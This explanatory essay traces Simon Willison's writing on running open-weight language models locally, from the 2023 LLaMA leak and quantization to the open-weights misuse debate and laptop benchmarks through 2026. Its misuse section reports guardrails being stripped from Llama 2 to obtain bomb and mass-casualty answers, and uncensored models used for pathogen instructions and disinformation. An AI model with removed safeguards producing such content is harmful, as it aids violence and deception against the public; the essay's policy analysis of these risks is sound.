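# Simon Willison on local and open-weight language models

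## Running LLaMA on a laptop in March 2023

Simon Willison is a British programmer who co-created Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and writes a long-running blog about software. In recent years most of his posts have been about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Programmers read them because he usually tries a new model soon after its release and publishes the commands and output, including failures, so that anyone can repeat the test. Since March 2023 he has also argued that people should be able to run these models on hardware they own. By November 2026 he had filed 166 posts under that subject.

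A language model consists mostly of weights (or parameters), the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights and a large enough machine can run the model. Most users instead rely on a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and is available through a website or programming interface. The company sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. A local model runs on a person's own computer or phone. That requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says. An open-source model must also have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and people dispute whether the developer must release the training data as well. Many open-weight models are far too large for a home computer.

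In early 2023, large language models seemed too big to run on a laptop. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion weights. According to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), these take up 326GB at 16 bits each, counting 1024³ bytes to the gigabyte, and a model of this size needs five data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80GB of memory each. Willison put the retail price of one such GPU, the NVIDIA A100, at $8,000 or more, so five would cost at least $40,000. OpenAI also had not released GPT-3's weights, so even someone who bought the GPUs could not have run it.

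### From Meta's servers to a MacBook

Meta announced a family of smaller models named LLaMA on 24 February 2023. They came in four sizes, named for their approximate number of weights: 7B (7 billion), 13B, 33B and 65B. Meta offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, deliberately kept their models small so that they would need less computing power to run. Earlier work had looked for the best model that a fixed amount of computing power could train. To make small models perform well, they trained them on far more text than was usual, with a trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models (a token is a short word or part of one). They reported that the 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57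 subjects, the 13B model scored 46.9%, GPT-3 43.9% and the 7B model 35.1%.

Meta controlled access to LLaMA for about a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on Friday 3 March, and that copies spread quickly. Someone else then proposed adding a BitTorrent link to Meta's code repository. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue sharing research models despite the leak.

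Meta's code was written for NVIDIA GPUs, so having the weights was not enough to run LLaMA at home. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a C++ program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. He had earlier rewritten OpenAI's speech recognition model to run on them too. The stated goal of llama.cpp was to run the model on a MacBook. Gerganov wrote that he had hacked it together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly".

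Willison got the 7B model running that night on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 64GB of memory, and the 13B model the next morning. He recorded the results in step-by-step notes that he published as he went, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (2023). Given the words "The first man on the moon was", the 7B model continued with Neil Armstrong's correct age, middle initial and landing date. It also wrote a working Python function. But when Willison asked for pun names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed cafés named after owls, goats and squirrels instead. The 13B model, asked the same about beavers, soon fell into repeating the word "Beaver". Willison could not find a prompt that produced a summary of a text.

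Part of the trouble was that Meta had not given LLaMA instruction tuning, which is further training of a finished model (fine-tuning) on examples of requests and good answers. The model could only continue a text, so users had to phrase each request as the beginning of a document. Willison's label for what ran on the laptop, "GPT-3 class", therefore needs qualifying. Meta's benchmarks support it for the 13B model but not really for the 7B, and the comparison is with OpenAI's original GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues cite an MMLU score of 77.4% for a later OpenAI model. Meta also tested full-size weights, while Willison was running a compressed copy.

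### How 14GB becomes 4GB

That compression is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take 14GB at 16 bits each and 3.5GB at 4 bits, so a laptop with 8GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, so the program has to choose them well. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that llama.cpp's original 4-bit format splits the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70. Dividing by 7 gives a scale of 0.10. The program then divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds to a whole number between −8 and 7, so 0.33 becomes 3 and −0.58 becomes −6. The file stores these whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the program multiplies each number by the scale and gets 0.30 and −0.60.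 These differences from the original weights reduce the model's quality.

Small blocks limit this loss of accuracy, because an unusually large weight coarsens the rounding only for the 31 other weights in its block. Frantar and colleagues had tried plain 4-bit rounding with one set of values for each row of a weight matrix. This made OPT-175B, an open model as large as GPT-3, worse at predicting text than an uncompressed model from the same family with 13 billion weights.

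The scales also explain why Willison's files were larger than the simple sum predicts. He reported 4GB for the 7B model and just under 8GB for the 13B, where 4 bits per weight would give 3.5GB and 6.5GB. According to uint256_t, in *llama.cpp の Q4_0 とか Q4_1 って何?*, a programmer's notes on the early formats, each scale took 32 bits. Spread over 32 weights, that adds one bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file really used 5. The model names are rounded too, since LLaMA 7B has 6.7 billion weights. With both corrections, and with file sizes in multiples of 1024 as computers often show them, the numbers agree:

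| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.7 billion | 13.0 billion |
| Size at 16 bits per weight | 13.4GB | 26.0GB |
| Size at 4 bits per weight | 3.4GB | 6.5GB |
| Size at 5 bits per weight (scales included) | 4.2GB | 8.1GB |
| The same, in multiples of 1024 | 3.9GB | 7.6GB |
| Files in Willison's notes | 3.9GB | two of 3.8GB |

(One number in the notes does not fit. Willison saw the 13B model using about 4GB of memory while it ran, which is hard to square with 7.6GB of weights, all of which the model needs for every token. The system monitor was probably not counting everything.)

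In March 2023 Willison remarked that he had not yet seen a robust comparison of how much quality the 4-bit files had lost. Kurt's measurements give an idea, though they are for a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original 4-bit format cut the file size by 71% and lowered the average over five benchmarks from 69.47 to 67.98. A newer 4-bit format lost only 0.3 points. The most compressed 3-bit format lost 4 points on average and 9 on school mathematics, so 4 bits was close to the lowest one could go without a large loss of quality. Quantization also makes a model faster, because the processor fetches less data from memory for each token. On Kurt's server, without a GPU, the original 4-bit format raised the speed from 2.8 to 4.4 tokens per second.

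### The case for openness

On Saturday 11 March, a day after the first run, Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he expected language models to follow the path of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers had released it openly in August 2022. People could make pictures on their own machines, and programmers could take the model apart and extend it. Willison credited the release with starting the wave of interest in generative AI. He thought a recent extension, ControlNet, had put Stable Diffusion ahead of its closed rivals Midjourney and DALL-E.

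Dozens of open language models already existed, but in Willison's view none had been easy to run on his own hardware, large enough to be useful (ideally matching GPT-3), and open enough to tinker with. LLaMA with llama.cpp came close on all three, but was weakest on openness. Willison acknowledged that LLaMA was not fully open and that its licence barred commercial products. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is inexact here, because most people experimenting with LLaMA were using leaked files.

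Behind the requirements lies a political claim. Willison wrote that the technology was "too important to be entirely controlled by a small group of companies". The post gives no argument for this beyond the observation that private organisations had built the best models and kept them under tight control. (It does concede that local models remove what limited control those companies had over misuse, from spam to automated radicalization.)

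Running LLaMA on a laptop shows that once a company has let a model's weights out, it no longer decides who uses them or how. Whether anyone outside a large company can make such a model is a separate question. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they had used 2,048 A100 GPUs for about five months to develop the LLaMA family. At Willison's price, those GPUs would cost more than $16 million. In a post of 17 March, later collected in his series *LLMs on personal devices*, Willison estimated that someone could train a model similar to GPT-3 for $85,000. That fits the 82,432 GPU-hours that Meta's researchers listed for the 7B model, at about a dollar an hour. But it covers only one successful run by people who already know what to do, and Meta's researchers needed the five months of development to learn that.

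### What followed within days

Other people repeated the result almost at once. On 12 March, *Local LLaMA on a Mac M1* (Rickard, 2023) described running the 13B model on an older 64GB Mac. The same day, Artem Andreenko got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer with 4GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March, Anish Thite had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A paragraph of 100 tokens would take about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 on the phone, so both were little more than demonstrations.

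A group at Stanford University released Alpaca that same Monday, and it mattered more because it added the instruction tuning that LLaMA lacked. The team wrote 175 sample tasks by hand and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more with answers, for about $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost under $100. In the team's own first evaluation, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) called the missing tuning "an enormous usability problem" and was struck by how little it had cost to fix. He pointed out that Stanford had probably tested the full 13.48GB model, not the 4GB version that fits on a small computer.

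Alpaca is weak evidence for independence from large companies, though, because it was built on Meta's weights and trained on output from an OpenAI model. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models. The Stanford team took down the public demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", as The Stanford Daily reported in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The code stayed online.

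### The forecast, and a look back

Willison ended the post of 11 March by predicting that, if Meta did not relax the licence, LLaMA would probably serve as proof that local models were feasible on consumer hardware, and people would build on something else. He wrote that the race was on for the first "fully open" model with abilities like ChatGPT's that people could run on their own devices.

The part of Willison's prediction about feasibility soon proved right. By 16 March he could pass on a report of BLOOMZ, a model whose licence allowed some commercial use, running on a laptop at 16 tokens per second. The part about replacement is harder to judge because it was conditional on Meta keeping its licence terms, and Meta relaxed them when it released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. Willison had allowed for that change but not expected it. People kept building on the Llama line for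 some time, but models with freer licences did replace the original LLaMA, and by 2026 Mistral, OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta itself had all released models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The prediction was therefore mostly right. Whether the successors are "fully open" depends on the old dispute over whether a model can be called open if its training data is unpublished, since an Apache licence on the weights does not oblige a developer to publish that data.

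Willison wrote about the episode again on 20 February 2026, when ggml.ai, the company behind llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models. Willison (2026) found it "hard to overstate" Gerganov's impact. In his account, Meta's release had depended on NVIDIA hardware, and Gerganov's program "kicked off the local model movement" by letting the model run on a much wider range of machines. This seems fair as a judgment about hardware, given how quickly the program was copied to other machines. But it leaves out the leak, without which Gerganov's program would have had far fewer users that weekend.

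The move also made the maintenance of llama.cpp more secure. gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026) reports that Hugging Face will supply long-term resources while the project stays open source and community-led. Willison was optimistic because Hugging Face had maintained its widely used Transformers library well. The announcement promised closer integration between Transformers and llama.cpp, which Willison thought could let new models work with llama.cpp as soon as they came out. He also welcomed the plan to improve packaging for casual users, which the llama.cpp team had mostly left to other developers.

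## The dispute over misuse, 2023 to 2024

The post announcing the first laptop run also listed ways people could use such a model to do harm: spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, fake news and disinformation, and automated radicalization. Willison wrote that he worried about radicalization "a lot". Until then, he thought, companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" by limiting what users could do with their models. Once people could run a model on their own hardware, he wrote, "even those controls are gone".

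Willison was not worried about "science fiction scenarios", because the model on his laptop was not an artificial general intelligence that would break free and take over the world. This was true of LLaMA 7B, which could not stay on the subject of otters, but it describes only one weak model and gives no way to tell when a later one should cause concern. Dividing the dangers into science fiction and everyday abuse also leaves out a person who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, which would be a catastrophe even though it requires no AI with aims of its own.

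Willison concluded from the list that people should work out the most constructive ways to use the technology, because it was "not going to be un-invented".

### Second thoughts in April

A month later Willison spoke to VentureBeat for a story on the debate over open models. On 10 April he reprinted his quotes and expanded on them in *Thoughts on AI safety in this era of increasingly powerful open source LLMs* (Willison, 2023). As his main example, he said OpenAI had filters to stop its models from writing something like a Hitler manifesto, but someone with a model on a laptop could train it further and "potentially train a fascist language model". People on 4chan were already trying to make "anti-woke" ones. He also returned to romance scams, which he thought criminals might now run on a massive scale.

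The post also raises the question of how good a model has to be. Willison had told VentureBeat that "maybe we don't need the cutting-edge for a lot of things", referring to tool use, in which a program lets the model run calculations or search for information. He suspected that any model able to summarize text reasonably well could do this, so a laptop model might be enough for an impressive assistant. If he was right, a laptop model might also be good enough for a scammer to use.

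He still leaned towards openness. He used the tools every day, they let him take on more ambitious projects, and he did not want "just a few giant companies" to control them. That felt "inherently wrong" to him, which is closer to a moral intuition than an argument, since he did not say what he expected the companies to do with their control. About regulation he was unsure. It might reduce the worst risks, but good laws are hard to write and legislatures move far more slowly than AI. (This is a doubt about whether regulation would work, and he raised no objection to it in principle.)

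Then he asked, "What if the risks of misuse outweigh the benefits of openness?" but did not answer. He wrote that most of the critics' arguments seemed "entirely correct" to him, leaving aside "paperclip" scenarios, in which an AI destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. He planned to keep teaching people to use the tools well and hoped he would not regret it.

### Harris's case for regulation

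In January 2024 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous" by David Evan Harris, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams. After the LLaMA leak, he had written in *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* (Harris, 2023) that he was "terrified" by what could happen next. The article is a shorter version of his December essay, *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023), which sets out his reasoning and proposed rules in full.

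Harris calls open-weight models "unsecured", partly because licence terms mean nothing to people who already operate outside the law. The argument starts from a comparison that readers can try for themselves. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude will usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb. People do find ways around the refusals, but the company can fix each weakness once it learns of it. With open weights, anyone can remove the refusals for good. Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and other people soon put "Llama 2 Uncensored" on Hugging Face with the guardrails stripped out. One of Harris's students installed it on a MacBook Pro in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about household bombs and about killing as many people as possible for $100,000. (Nobody seems to have checked whether the answers would have worked.)

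Harris's other example is GPT-4Chan, which its creator trained to produce hate speech in the style of the message board 4chan. Hugging Face eventually removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere. So an extremist model like the one in Willison's example already existed.

Because no company runs the model for users, there is also nobody to monitor them, ban them or limit how much text they generate, and they can fine-tune the model to be better at abuse. A developer who later finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the weights, so Harris calls a release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Harris is most concerned about organised groups such as intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates and terrorists. By Harris's estimate there are hundreds or even thousands of these, and few could train a comparable model themselves, since that can cost tens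 or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The main proposals are:

- a pause on all new open-weight releases until developers meet the other requirements, and until removing a model's guardrails is not much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch
- registration and licensing of models above a threshold, with a regulator that can block them
- legal liability for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", shared to some degree by sites that host the models, such as Hugging Face
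- risk assessments, independent audits and watermarks in generated content, with the removal of models that lack watermarks by a deadline
- duties for others, such as labels on social networks that show where content came from.

Nearly all of this except the pause would apply to hosted models too, though Harris acknowledges that their developers could comply much more easily.

The proposal is stricter than it first appears. A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion weights. The 13B LLaMA that Willison ran in March 2023 would have qualified on size alone. Developers also had no known way to satisfy the condition on guardrails. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, found that the usual safety measures "do not reliably work" on such models. It thought that weakening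 a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might help, but that understanding of how well this works was limited. Harris wanted developers to be free to release models they could show to be safe from harmful repurposing. Nobody could have shown that for a capable general-purpose model in 2024, so the pause would have had no foreseeable end.

### Willison's reply

On 15 January 2024 Willison joined Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal on their podcast, Oxide and Friends, to respond to the article in the episode *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison* (2024). In a blog post with the same title, he called the article "a very poorly considered op-ed".

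In *Talking about Open Source LLMs on Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2024) published three hand-edited excerpts from the conversation. In one, he repeated the March 2023 claim in stronger terms, saying that complete control by a small group of companies would be "genuinely disastrous". He had been very nervous when only OpenAI and Anthropic had good models, but said "today I'm not afraid of that at all" because dozens of organisations had since built one. He put the minimum cost of training a useful model at about $35,000, though he noted that most cost millions.

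This reply does not address Harris's points about removed guardrails, organised criminals or liability. The two also agree here, since Harris writes that no single entity should be a gatekeeper to AI. The reply also weakens part of Willison's case, because if dozens of organisations can already build these models, one more open release does less to prevent a monopoly than LLaMA did. Willison could answer that the competition lasts only while organisations are free to publish, and that Harris's pause would end that freedom. That is a good objection to a general pause, but it does not show that any particular model should be released.

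### What follows from the fact that weights cannot be recalled

Both men rely on the same fact but draw opposite conclusions. Willison concludes that people should make the best of a technology that will not go away. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Open-Source LLMs* (2023), arguing that so many researchers in so many countries were modifying language models that governments could no longer dictate what research people did and could only regulate use or offer incentives.

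This seems right for a model that is already out, since no rule would have brought back the leaked copies of LLaMA. But when a model is still on its developer's servers, uncertainty about the danger favours waiting, because the developer can release it later but cannot reverse a release. Schneier's point is also mostly about modifying existing models, which is cheap, while far fewer groups can train a much stronger one.

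Waiting also delays the benefits to users, and it achieves little if a competitor is about to publish an equally strong model. How much it achieves depends on how far ahead the developer is, and neither Willison nor Harris tries to estimate that.

*Thoughts on open source AI*, an online essay from the time of Llama 2, suggests deciding case by case whether to release a model's weights. Before release, someone would test which new harms the weights make possible, including after fine-tuning. The developer would then work with others on defences, such as tools that detect AI-written phishing or screening of orders by DNA suppliers, and could publish the weights once these were in place. The procedure is modelled on computer security, where researchers who find a flaw give the affected parties time to fix it before publishing the details. Google allowed 90 days when it broke the SHA-1 hash function.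 For AI there would be no deadline, so a model with a dangerous ability would stay unreleased until there was a defence against it.

The essay's author thought that Llama 2 would pass without new defences, but endorsed the plan only "~50%", because evaluators might miss something and a later tool could make a harmless model dangerous after its release. One commenter objected that the rule would probably amount to a ban on releasing general-purpose models, because they could do harm in too many ways for anyone to rule them all out. The commenter also doubted that anyone but the largest developers could evaluate models well. Both objections may well be right. Still, the proposal bases the decision on what a model can do, and Willison's argument does not take this into account. His argument would support releasing a model that could design a pathogen as much as it supports releasing LLaMA 7B.

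### Weighing power against misuse

Willison never says how much misuse would change his mind, and it is hard to see how he could. He would have to weigh harms like scams, which have identifiable victims and a sum of money lost, against the harm from a few companies controlling AI, which would be spread over everyone, might take decades to appear, and depends on what those companies choose to do.

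Researchers at Stanford have proposed measuring how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tech Brew (2024) interviewed Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote a paper in Science on this "marginal risk". *Thoughts on open source AI* mentions a hackathon where participants got useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the 1918 influenza virus from a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on virology data. It is unclear how much worse they would have done with only the internet, so the result does not show how much the model added. Even a perfect measure of marginal risk would cover only misuse, and the value of keeping power dispersed would remain a matter of judgment.

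Harris would address concentration in other ways, including publicly funded infrastructure for building AI and rules against monopolies. These might widen access, but they would not give Willison a model that nobody can withdraw. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes that open models break up oligopolies. Alpaca gives this view some support, since the Stanford team depended on both Meta and OpenAI. Atkinson wants open models to meet the same legal standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow exemption for non-commercial research.

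The Commerce Department's report of July 2024 took a middle position. According to R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, it found "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restricting weights at that time, but declined to rule out future restrictions. This was the outcome Willison preferred, though the stated reason was a lack of evidence. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons and a supporter of sharing, was more worried about future models. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he grants that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but warns that future ones might. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes managing this risk with tiers, in which stronger models face stricter conditions and perhaps only verified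 users can get the weights of some.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Willison was right that company controls would not survive the release of weights. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models carried the site's content warning. In April 2023, the month of Willison's post about fascist models, 42 new ones appeared, compared with 872 in March 2025. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Of all the applications, 43% mention Ollama, a program for running models locally.

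These figures measure supply. A malicious program in a public repository may have no users, and three quarters of the applications were not in that class. Assessing harm requires evidence of what particular groups have done.

CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that imitate news outlets, is a well-documented case of misuse for disinformation. In 2024 it was publishing AI-generated text under more than 1,000 invented author profiles, and in three days in May it registered 120 new websites, aimed mainly at the US elections. The security company Recorded Future (2024) found that, as of early June, CopyCop's new AI-generated content had "little to no amplification on social media". Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) later reported that the network was running uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3, probably two versions of the 8-billion-weight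 model, on its own machines instead of relying on Western AI services.

No American company can close the network's account, which is the loss of control Willison had described. It is doubtful that the model made the propaganda more effective. Recorded Future judged CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, but found that its methods, which also include deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers, were broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements. A model with 8 billion weights is only slightly larger than LLaMA 7B, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Propagandists do not need the most advanced models, and holding back the next, stronger one would not have stopped them. Willison's advice to adapt is stronger for this kind of misuse than for weapons, where the danger depends much more on what the model can do.

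Automation had not replaced human labour in romance scams by late 2025. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds. In "romance-baiting", scammers build up a victim's trust over time and then steer them to a fraudulent investment site. Trafficked or coerced workers did much of this work, each handling dozens of conversations at once. The researchers also ran a controlled seven-day study of conversations between people and models to find out whether a language model could take over. The study tests a threat that may be close, but it concerns language models in general, so it cannot show how much open weights add. None of these studies measures the effect of open models on radicalization, the harm that had worried Willison most.

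## What the laptop tests showed, 2023 to 2026

The models Harris and Willison were arguing about could not yet do very much. How much local models help or harm people depends on what the models can do, and Willison's tests have been an informal record of their abilities since the first LLaMA run.

### Pelicans and Space Invaders

Many of Willison's tests use LLM, a command-line program he wrote that sends a prompt to a language model and prints the answer. Plugins connect it to both local and hosted models, which makes it easy to compare their answers to the same question. In May 2025 Willison used a plugin for Apple computers to download Qwen3-8B, a 4.3GB model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could then question it with a short command. Willison (2025) found the model good enough for small jobs such as summarizing short articles, writing simple database queries and producing Python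 code from a paragraph of instructions, all in 4 to 5GB of memory.

The best-known test is a single prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates, so the model has to place the wheels and the bird's legs without seeing the result. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and Willison assumed that no training data would contain the combination. In *2025*, his review of that year, Willison (2025) recalls that he meant the test as a joke in October 2024 and later noticed that better models seemed to draw better pelicans, though he had no explanation for this.

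Willison usually publishes one pelican drawing per model and setting, and judges it by eye. A drawing shows that the model can write a fairly long piece of valid code on that machine, and how long it takes. One drawing each is not enough to rank two models of similar ability, because the next attempt may look quite different. Willison has never claimed that the test shows much more than this. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) calls it a "pale imitation" of a proper set of evaluations. In April 2026 a 20.9GB Qwen model on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) took this mainly as a sign that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark". By September he was calling it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark" (*2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison, 2026).

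Companies may also train their models for the pelican test. At the end of 2025 Willison thought they did not, because even the best models still drew bad pelicans. That reason no longer holds, because in October 2026 Willison (2026), in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, called the pelicans from Google's Gemini 4 Argon excellent. He also noted that Google is the only company whose staff he knows to have worked specifically on SVG. Nobody has shown that Google trained on pelicans, but a good pelican is now weaker evidence of general ability than it was in 2024.

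Willison also asks models to write the arcade game Space Invaders as a web page, which is easier to judge because the game either works or doesn't. In July 2025, GLM-4.5 Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote a working version on his laptop, with plain rectangles for invaders. Two other models did worse within a week, according to *23 posts tagged “lm-studio”* (Willison, 2026). A 32GB Qwen model drew well-drawn invaders that advanced for a moment before the screen went blank. The uncompressed version on Alibaba's servers also failed, in its case because everything moved too fast, so quantization probably didn't cause the problem. XBai o4, a 25GB model, took more than ten minutes to write a game in which the invaders never fired, and Willison doubted anyone could win it.

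Willison suspected that GLM-4.5 Air had done better than the Qwen model because it was a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But XBai o4 also reasoned, at great length. One or two attempts at a game by each model were too few to show whether reasoning explained the difference.

### From GPT-4 class to Qwen 3.8 27B

By late 2024 Willison was losing interest in local models. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released that December, changed his mind because he considered it "GPT-4 class" and it ran on the 64GB MacBook Pro he had used for LLaMA in March 2023. He had assumed that this quality needed a server with at least one GPU costing over $40,000. But the model took up so much memory that he seldom ran it. "GPT-4 class" also refers to the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which was 21 months old when Llama 3.3 came out. By the end of 2024, 70 models ranked above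 it on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

Smaller models then improved quickly. In January 2025 Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion weights, seemed to Willison about as good as Llama 3.3 70B while using a third of the memory. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B and reported that it beat the company's earlier model with 397 billion weights on all major coding benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, ran a 16.8GB quantized copy of the 55.6GB original. It drew a pelican that was "outstanding" for a model of its size in just under three minutes, at about 25 tokens per second. Gerganov, the author of llama.cpp, wrote in June that he had used this model almost daily for six weeks, for "small mundane tasks". His regular use is better evidence that the model is useful than any drawing, though few people are as well equipped as he is to get a local model working.

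Qwen 3.8 27B followed on 14 August 2026. For *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a 17GB copy on a MacBook Pro with 128GB of memory and on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI work. The model marked the positions of two pelicans in a photograph almost exactly and wrote a working web page to display the marks. It also drew the best pelican Willison had got from a local model, but this took 21 minutes because the default setting made it produce 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of drawing. When asked for a circle, it spent several minutes designing an animated one. With reasoning switched off, it drew the pelican in just over two minutes, but the bicycle was badly shaped and the web page put the marks in the wrong place.

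The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Willison (2026) pointed out in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* that this equalled OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 28 and 63 times as many weights. This is the strongest evidence in the record because someone else ran the tests and there were many of them. However, the company's cost chart in October listed the model at its highest reasoning setting, so the score probably belongs to the mode that took 21 minutes to draw a pelican. The older GLM-4.7 scored 68 in December 2025, which makes sense only if the scale has changed, so scores from different years are not comparable.

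On 3 November 2026 Willison reported, again with surprise, that Qwen 3.8 27B running on his laptop could interpret the weights of a small neural network when given them as text. He had tried an example from researchers who had just found that the best hosted models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, could both read and alter such weights.

### Adding numbers with and without reasoning

The most careful of Willison's experiments uses arithmetic. Colin Frasier had asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to add two numbers and give the answer in words. He tried every combination of lengths from 1 to 13 digits, which makes 169 combinations, with 30 random pairs for each. By the end of October 2026 Willison had repeated this with a 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.8 27B on the DGX Spark, where he could be sure that the model had no calculator. (He had GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, run the experiment for him.)

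*166 posts tagged “local-llms”* (Willison, 2026) records that, with reasoning off, the model got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or 23.6%. It was nearly perfect with one- and two-digit numbers. It was right 53% of the time with two five-digit numbers, 13% of the time with two seven-digit numbers, and never when both numbers had eleven digits or more. Averaging the cells of Frasier's chart gives GPT-4o about 50%, so the newer model was clearly worse at this task.

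The pattern makes sense because an answer in words starts with the leading digits, which can depend on carries from later digits. The answer to one of the sums, 4,299,366,105,622 + 6,088,794,067,970, starts "ten trillion, three hundred and eighty-eight billion", and the final "eight" is right only if the model has already carried a 1 from the millions. A model that answers immediately has to work out every carry correctly before it starts writing.

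With reasoning on, the model wrote one number under the other, added them column by column from the right, and noted each carry. It got 167 of 169 right. This run was much slower, so Willison tried only one pair of numbers for each combination of lengths. He expected the errors to fall elsewhere if he ran it again, so the chart cannot show which lengths are difficult. The overall result is still solid, because two errors or fewer would be very unlikely if the true success rate were below 95%.

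Much of what a 17GB model can do depends on letting it write at length, which is slow on a laptop. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens per second from Qwen 3.8 27B, compared with 74 from hosted GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 from Luna. He said speed was the only thing keeping him from using Qwen every day. The blog Pedal Assist Coding reported that switching to a smaller compressed version, in the hope that it would be faster, had no obvious effect.

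### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen 3.8 27B is slow because it is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The processor has to read all 17GB from memory each time. The DGX Spark's memory delivers 273GB per second, which limits this method to about 16 tokens per second (273 ÷ 17), the low end of Willison's range. To speed this up, a mechanism that needs less computation can predict several tokens ahead. The full model then checks them together, reading its weights once for several tokens. On the Spark this raised the speed by about 72%.

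A mixture-of-experts model reads only a fraction of its weights for each token. Most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. The name Qwen3.6-35B-A3B means that the model has 35 billion weights in total, of which 3 billion are active for each token. All the experts normally have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Couch (2026) explains in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* that such a model needs about as much memory as a dense model of the same total size but runs about as fast as a dense model with 3 or 4 billion weights.

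A laptop can also run a model that doesn't fit in its memory. In March 2026 Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a MacBook Pro with 48GB of memory, although the compressed model took up at least 120GB. His program kept 5.5GB of shared weights in memory and read the experts chosen for each token from disk. He also cut the number of experts per token from ten to four. Apple researchers had described the method of reading weights from disk in 2023, and Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to turn their paper into fast code.

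How much this reduced the model's quality is unclear. Claude reported that storing the experts at 2 bits made no visible difference, but Willison found its description of the tests "quite thin". Woods later went back to 4 bits, which made the model slower, after discovering that the 2-bit version could not call tools reliably. Others soon used the method for Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights.

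| Model | Weights (active per token) | File | Machine | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion (all) | 16.8GB | not stated | 26 |
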